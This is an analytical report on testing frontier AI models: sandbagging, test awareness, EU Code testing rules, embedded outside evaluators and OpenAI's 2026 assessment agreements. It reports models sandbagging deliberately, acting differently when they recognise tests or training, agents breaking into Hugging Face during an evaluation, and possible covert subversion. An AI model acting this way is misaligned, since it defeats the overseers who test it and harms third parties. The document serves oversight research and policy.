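| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The other two rows show that awareness rose, so a tester who relied on the first row would wrongly conclude that it had fallen. Anthropic's own investigation also found high rates of awareness that the model did not put into words. METR's access to Sol's chain of thought was therefore valuable, but it was not enough to determine whether Sol was behaving differently because it knew it was being tested.

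A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem for a test of ability only if the model then deliberately underperforms, or sandbags. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and similar signs, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. By the 3/*n* rule, explicit sandbagging that this check could detect probably occurred in fewer than 0.3% of transcripts. The rule puts no limit on sandbagging that the check would miss, and Anthropic acknowledged that sufficiently subtle, unspoken sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

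An experiment with known sandbaggers supports that caution. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify them by examining their answers and internal workings or by training them further. For the short term, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the same kind of tasks as the test to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to detect it.

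### Recovering hidden ability by training

Such training normally requires correct answers, which testers may not have when a model's abilities exceed their own. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 paper by Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, studied whether weaker supervisors would be good enough. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, one team trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. A second team then tried to recover the model's ability in mathematics, science and programming, with only ten verified answers and two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, as supervisors.

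Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. The model either learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak supervisor or never tried a correct answer that training could reward. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, did better. It recovered 85% to 94% of the model's true performance with GPT-4o-mini's answers as examples, but only 40% in mathematics with Llama's. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked best, recovering 88% to 99% even with Llama as the supervisor. Fine-tuning broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, so it gave some correct answers that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

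The method worked much less well when the model could tell training from deployment. With Llama as the supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Such a model can answer correctly during training, so that there is nothing to correct, and return to wrong answers afterwards. Ryd and colleagues' method therefore requires training and deployment to look identical to the model, and AISI's results with Opus 4.6 suggest that this is getting harder to achieve.

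Researchers had trained these models to sandbag, and a habit they trained in recently may be easier to remove than one a model developed on its own. The tasks were also short and had a single step. In a long programming or research task, a model would have many more places to introduce a subtle error, and testers would find it harder to tell sabotage from an honest mistake.

Depending on this condition, the recovery figures can put a model's true score above or below a danger threshold. If training recovers a share *r* of a model's true ability, the true score is the measured score divided by *r*. Suppose a model scores 25% on a mathematics test after the full training, and the danger threshold is 50%. With *r* = 0.88, the true score is about 28%, well below the threshold, but with *r* = 0.36 it is about 69%. Ryd and colleagues could calculate *r* because they knew how well the model performed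 before they taught it to hide its ability. A developer testing a new model has no such earlier score.

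## New rules and deeper access for outside evaluators (July 2025 to December 2026)

Until July 2025, developers largely decided for themselves how hard and how long to test a model, and which version to test. That month the European Commission published a code of practice that covers elicitation, testing time and changes to a model after testing. Evaluators argued that testing just before release was too late. In 2026 OpenAI let several of them work inside the company, though critics found the terms too narrow.

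### What the EU Code requires of a test

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act until formal European standards take effect in August 2027 or later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its lead drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

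A company that signs the Code commits to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". It must minimise the risk of underelicitation and sandbagging, for example by fine-tuning the model and adapting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing power per answer. Testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario, and their elicitation must match the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools of products that the developer plans to build around it.

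The second standard is relevant to the dispute over Pro versions because a company that planned to sell a version with much more computation per question would have to test it in a comparable set-up. The first standard resembles Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which was also based on what a realistic attacker could get out of a model. Neither standard specifies when a tester can stop, so a developer with a mediocre scaffold could still claim to have met them.

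Signatories also have to give testers enough computing budget for repeated runs, engineering help to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower scores, and relevant information about the model, such as its system prompt and earlier test results. A developer that left evaluators to guess a model's tool formats, as METR had to do with o1, would probably not meet these terms.

The Code also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for underelicitation, improvements after the assessment, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. Critics had objected in April 2025 that OpenAI's framework lacked such a margin.

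The reference to past accuracy suggests a method. Suppose a developer looks back at five earlier models and finds that later elicitation raised their scores on the same tests by 4, 6, 9, 11 and 15 points. The average is 9, but a margin of 9 would have been too small for two of the five. A margin of 15 would have covered all of them. If the next model's gain comes from the same distribution as the others, each of the six gains is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the next one exceeds 15 is 1/6. In general, with *n* past models, the chance that the next gain exceeds every earlier one is

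*1 / (n + 1).*

A developer would need records for at least 20 models to bring the chance of failure below 5%. Few developers have tested that many on the same tasks, and gains from elicitation may change from one generation to the next. Even so, a margin of 15 with a stated one-in-six chance of failure would be more informative than an assurance that the developer had taken uncertainty into account.

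### Twenty business days

Under the Code, both a developer's own evaluators and outside ones must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and testing methods. METR's three weeks with GPT-5, one of the longest outside testing periods with known dates, came to about 15 business days.

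The figure is an example, not a minimum. The time required depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. A developer rerunning an automated test already used on five models could reasonably argue for less time, while testers looking for an unfamiliar ability might need more. In a passage of its AEF-1 standard quoted by miclchen, the AI Evaluator Forum considers the same figure often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

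A longer window can also make the version problem worse. Signatories must finish their assessment before they put a model on the market, but they may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so some of the testing can take place on earlier checkpoints. If the developer stops changing the model only five business days before launch, three-quarters of the testing in a 20-business-day window takes place on checkpoints that users never receive. To give testers all 20 days with the final version, the developer would have to stop training four weeks before launch.

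### Which version counts

The Code does not require the tested checkpoint to match the shipped one, but signatories must assess the most advanced versions of a model, including those with few or no safeguards, and report how scores compare across versions. If they deliberately change a model in a way that materially undermines their safety case, they must finish a new assessment before the change reaches the market. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to more tools, and more computing power at inference (when the model answers).

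A lot depends on how "materially" is interpreted. In December 2024 OpenAI argued that the training after o1's tested checkpoint had brought only incremental improvements, and it could make the same argument under the Code. But it would have to justify that conclusion to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, by the time of release. With o1, readers waited two weeks for the argument. The Code's mention of inference computing power also makes it harder to release a much stronger Pro version based on tests of the standard one.

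The Code contains an exemption that could repeat the o1 problem. Developers need no outside evaluator for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, which may be one already on the market when the Code came out. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

- it creates no materially different risk scenario;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
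- it has no known differences that could foreseeably make it materially riskier.

The near-final o1 would have met the second condition on several of OpenAI's tests, where it scored below o1-preview, even though the released version was apparently better. The third condition might have caught the problem, because OpenAI knew about the later training. The Code also requires the benchmarks to meet its elicitation standard and the comparison to include a wide safety margin. If a developer applied these safeguards loosely, a weak test would produce a low score and also remove the outside evaluator who might have noticed that the score was too low.

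A second exemption applies when a developer searches for a qualified outside evaluator and finds none. The developer then has to account for the extra uncertainty. A public call open for 20 business days is one way to search, so a developer using it has to start early.

### What enforcement changed

The AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

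The Code is still only one way of complying with the Act, so 20 business days is not a legal minimum. But if a developer gives its testers six days, the AI Office can now require it to explain why that was enough, how the testers elicited the model's abilities and which version they used. Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request, which would help an official spot failures caused by a broken scaffold.

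Other readers gain less, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them. The Code could therefore improve testing without ending complaints about poor disclosure.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report on their risk assessments, but they do not set a minimum number of testing days or a standard for elicitation, or require the tested checkpoint to match the released one.

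### The case for testing earlier

METR objects to relying mainly on tests before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a developer's staff could misuse a powerful model inside the company, that the model could misbehave there, and that someone could steal its weights even if the model was only being stored. METR accepts that such tests can prevent many harms, but it also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure it throughout development and disclose more.

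How persuasive this is depends on the threat. A developer with a model that can automate AI research can start using it that way long before customers see it, so a test in the week before launch would miss the period that matters. A novice seeking help with a biological weapon normally gets access only at release, unless someone steals the weights, so a final test is still timely for that threat.

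UK AISI suggests testing at points throughout a model's life when the risk is likely to have increased. Triggers would include a model exceeding the previous best during training, a significant change to a released system, such as a new tool or a longer context window, and an outside development that lets users draw out new abilities. The last trigger would replace part of the elicitation allowance, because a developer that retests when someone invents a better scaffold has less need to predict the invention. Retesting for this purpose works only if the developer can still restrict the model, which it cannot do once the weights are public.

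METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 offers periodic assessment as an alternative to a separate assessment for each launch. A fixed schedule can cover models that a company uses but has not released, and it avoids pressure from a launch date, but it leaves gaps between assessments. Under the EU Code, signatories must normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold over six months. A schedule therefore works best together with triggers like those AISI proposes.

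In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showing that AI systems can cause harm before they are released. According to METR's investigation the following month, this happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. The harm came from testing inside OpenAI rather than a customer's misuse of a released product. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation, but the confirmed break-in alone supports METR's argument.

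In September, Apollo Research used the incident to argue for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its staff and internal systems. Apollo Research (2026) had argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, because a model able to recognise tests might appear harmless in them and behave differently in use. Apollo had already run into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6.

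Apollo Research has also proposed outside assessments of training runs. A third party would examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion, so the developer would gain credibility without revealing secrets. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, which an outside group can develop by working with several companies. The plan depends on such assessments becoming normal practice, because a group with only one cooperative client would not get that experience. Readers would have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence, so the evaluator's independence would matter more than in an ordinary test.

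### Pledges and a first pilot

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts.

By then OpenAI had already tried a limited version. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave the two access to its internal code and documents and to some of its technical staff. They were accompanied on site and had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The review period had 16 business days, so they had at most 32 working days between them.

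METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. This is a significant weakness because readers cannot judge whether a missing passage would have changed their view. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

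### The four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. It promised them access, where their work required it, to resources such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can talk to |
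| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Narrower than METR's own October proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No publication of results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | – | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

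Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

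Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot because readers will at least know that information is missing.

METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run. It can sample checkpoints, examine records of the model's behaviour and run elicitation experiments. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, ideally with the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". A second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further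 agreement about its scope.

### Employee-level access

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen four good partners, but he said the agreements did not fulfill Altman's pledge. The engagements are short pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

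That last omission matters most for disputes over conclusions that a model is below a risk threshold. In 2025 Adler could not tell from public documents whether OpenAI was fine-tuning its newest models for misuse tests, as it had promised. An evaluator who could read internal plans and question the responsible staff could probably have found out quickly. But the November agreements cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology or cybersecurity, or whether testers had enough time to find out. Transluce may get closer to these questions in 2027, when it is due to receive information on how test results affect release decisions.

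Other critics focused on the limits on whom assessors could talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement could discourage the employees with the most to report, especially since OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration.

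One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements to their access. He had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment. The former employees have a personal dispute with OpenAI, but Balesni described something he saw himself, and the published terms fit his account.

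OpenAI said it was balancing deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

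Some of these reasons are sound. According to Reuters, AI companies fear that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The risk is real for groups that work with several developers, and Apollo's proposal depends on evaluators doing that. But OpenAI trusts its employees with secrets under confidentiality agreements, and it could ask evaluators to sign similar ones. The lack of standards is a reason to start carefully, but it does not explain why Altman promised more in September.

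Mowshowitz is therefore right that the agreements fall short of the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, went further and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what assessors investigate. The criticism is fair for Apollo's access to staff and Transluce's access to documents, but less so for METR's work, because METR chooses its own priorities within the agreed run.

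The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. Goodfire's assignment is the hardest to fit into this definition. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, since Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. That help may well make models safer, but it should not count as an outside check.

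OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. The programme probably meets that commitment, which requires less than employee-level access.

### What access can prove

Once the companies had committed to letting evaluators in, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make the results useful. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why access alone is not enough. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site in total. They had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three,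 wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The earlier rule for a run of failures can be adapted to show what this costs. Suppose that a share *p* of all transcripts contain some dangerous behaviour and that a reviewer notices a share *s* of these cases. A randomly chosen transcript then leads to a finding with probability *s × p*. If the reviewer examines *n* transcripts and finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about

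*3 / (s × n).*

| Reviewers | Transcripts examined (*n*) | Share of cases noticed (*s*) | Upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 90% | 0.11% |
| AI agents | 100,000 | 30% | 0.01% |

The figures are invented. The formula does not include the total number of transcripts the company holds, so access to ten times as many improves the bound only if someone examines more of them. Delegating to unreliable agents can be sensible, because in this example their speed outweighs their poor judgement. But the calculation assumes they miss cases at random. If the agents always overlook a particular kind of deception, *s* is zero for that kind, and no number of transcripts gives a bound.

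The second row also shows a limit on what Apollo could conclude about one of the claims it is to assess, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If OpenAI had ten million transcripts, an upper bound of 0.01% would still allow up to 1,000 attempts. Reviewing a sample can show that attempts are rare, but to support the claim that there were none, Apollo would have to search all the records with a method it had tested on known cases.

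### A waiting period tied to the weights

Under a proposal from November 2026, a developer would file a fingerprint of a model's weights and then wait for a fixed period before releasing the model. The fingerprint could be a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that holds the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the code, so a developer could file it without giving away the model.

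The proposal would do the most to settle the dispute over versions. If testers received the fingerprinted weights and the released model had the same fingerprint, nobody could dispute that the two were "basically identical", as OpenAI put it in 2025. But the fingerprint would not cover the rest of the system. A Pro version can use the same weights as the standard model, and a different harness can change a score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, so developers would also have to file the system prompt, tools and computing settings. For a model with secret weights, an inspector would also need access to the company's servers to check that customers were getting the filed version.

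The proposal would partly settle the dispute over time, because everyone would know when the wait began and how long it lasted. But like Adler's proposed minimum testing period, it would also have to guarantee evaluators access to the model. Otherwise, a developer could give them the model for only the last week of a four-week wait.

More testing time would not settle the dispute over elicitation. Testers could use it to repair their scaffolds, and time was the main thing they lacked with o1-preview, but they could still use poor methods. Some measurements would also stay unclear no matter how long testing lasted. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating left METR without a time horizon estimate it trusted.

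In ordinary circumstances, the delay seems to put a model only modestly behind. If time horizons double every four months, or about 122 days, a model released 28 days late has a time horizon about 15% shorter than the newest model's (2^(−28/122) ≈ 0.85). With a doubling time of seven months, it is about 9% shorter. The extra delay is smaller for a developer that already tests its final version for a week or two. A company that waited alone could lose customers to faster rivals, which is a reason to impose the rule on every company.

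Repairs to a released model are a bigger problem. If a developer fixed a dangerous flaw by further training, the fingerprint would change and the wait would restart, so users would keep the flawed version for another four weeks. The developer could sometimes add an outside filter instead. Regulators could exempt small or urgent changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are small, and the argument about versions would return. Compressing the weights to make a model cheaper to run would also change the fingerprint, perhaps with little effect on the model's abilities.

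The proposal also faces METR's objection that models can be dangerous before release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless the developer also delays further development and internal use. It cites Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months as an example of this strategy. During such a delay, a company can use the model to build its successor while everyone else knows only the older one, which widens the gap between its internal systems and the public's understanding of them. Extending the wait to internal use would prevent that, but it would burden the company far more, because for four weeks it could use a model that speeds up its research only for the tests.
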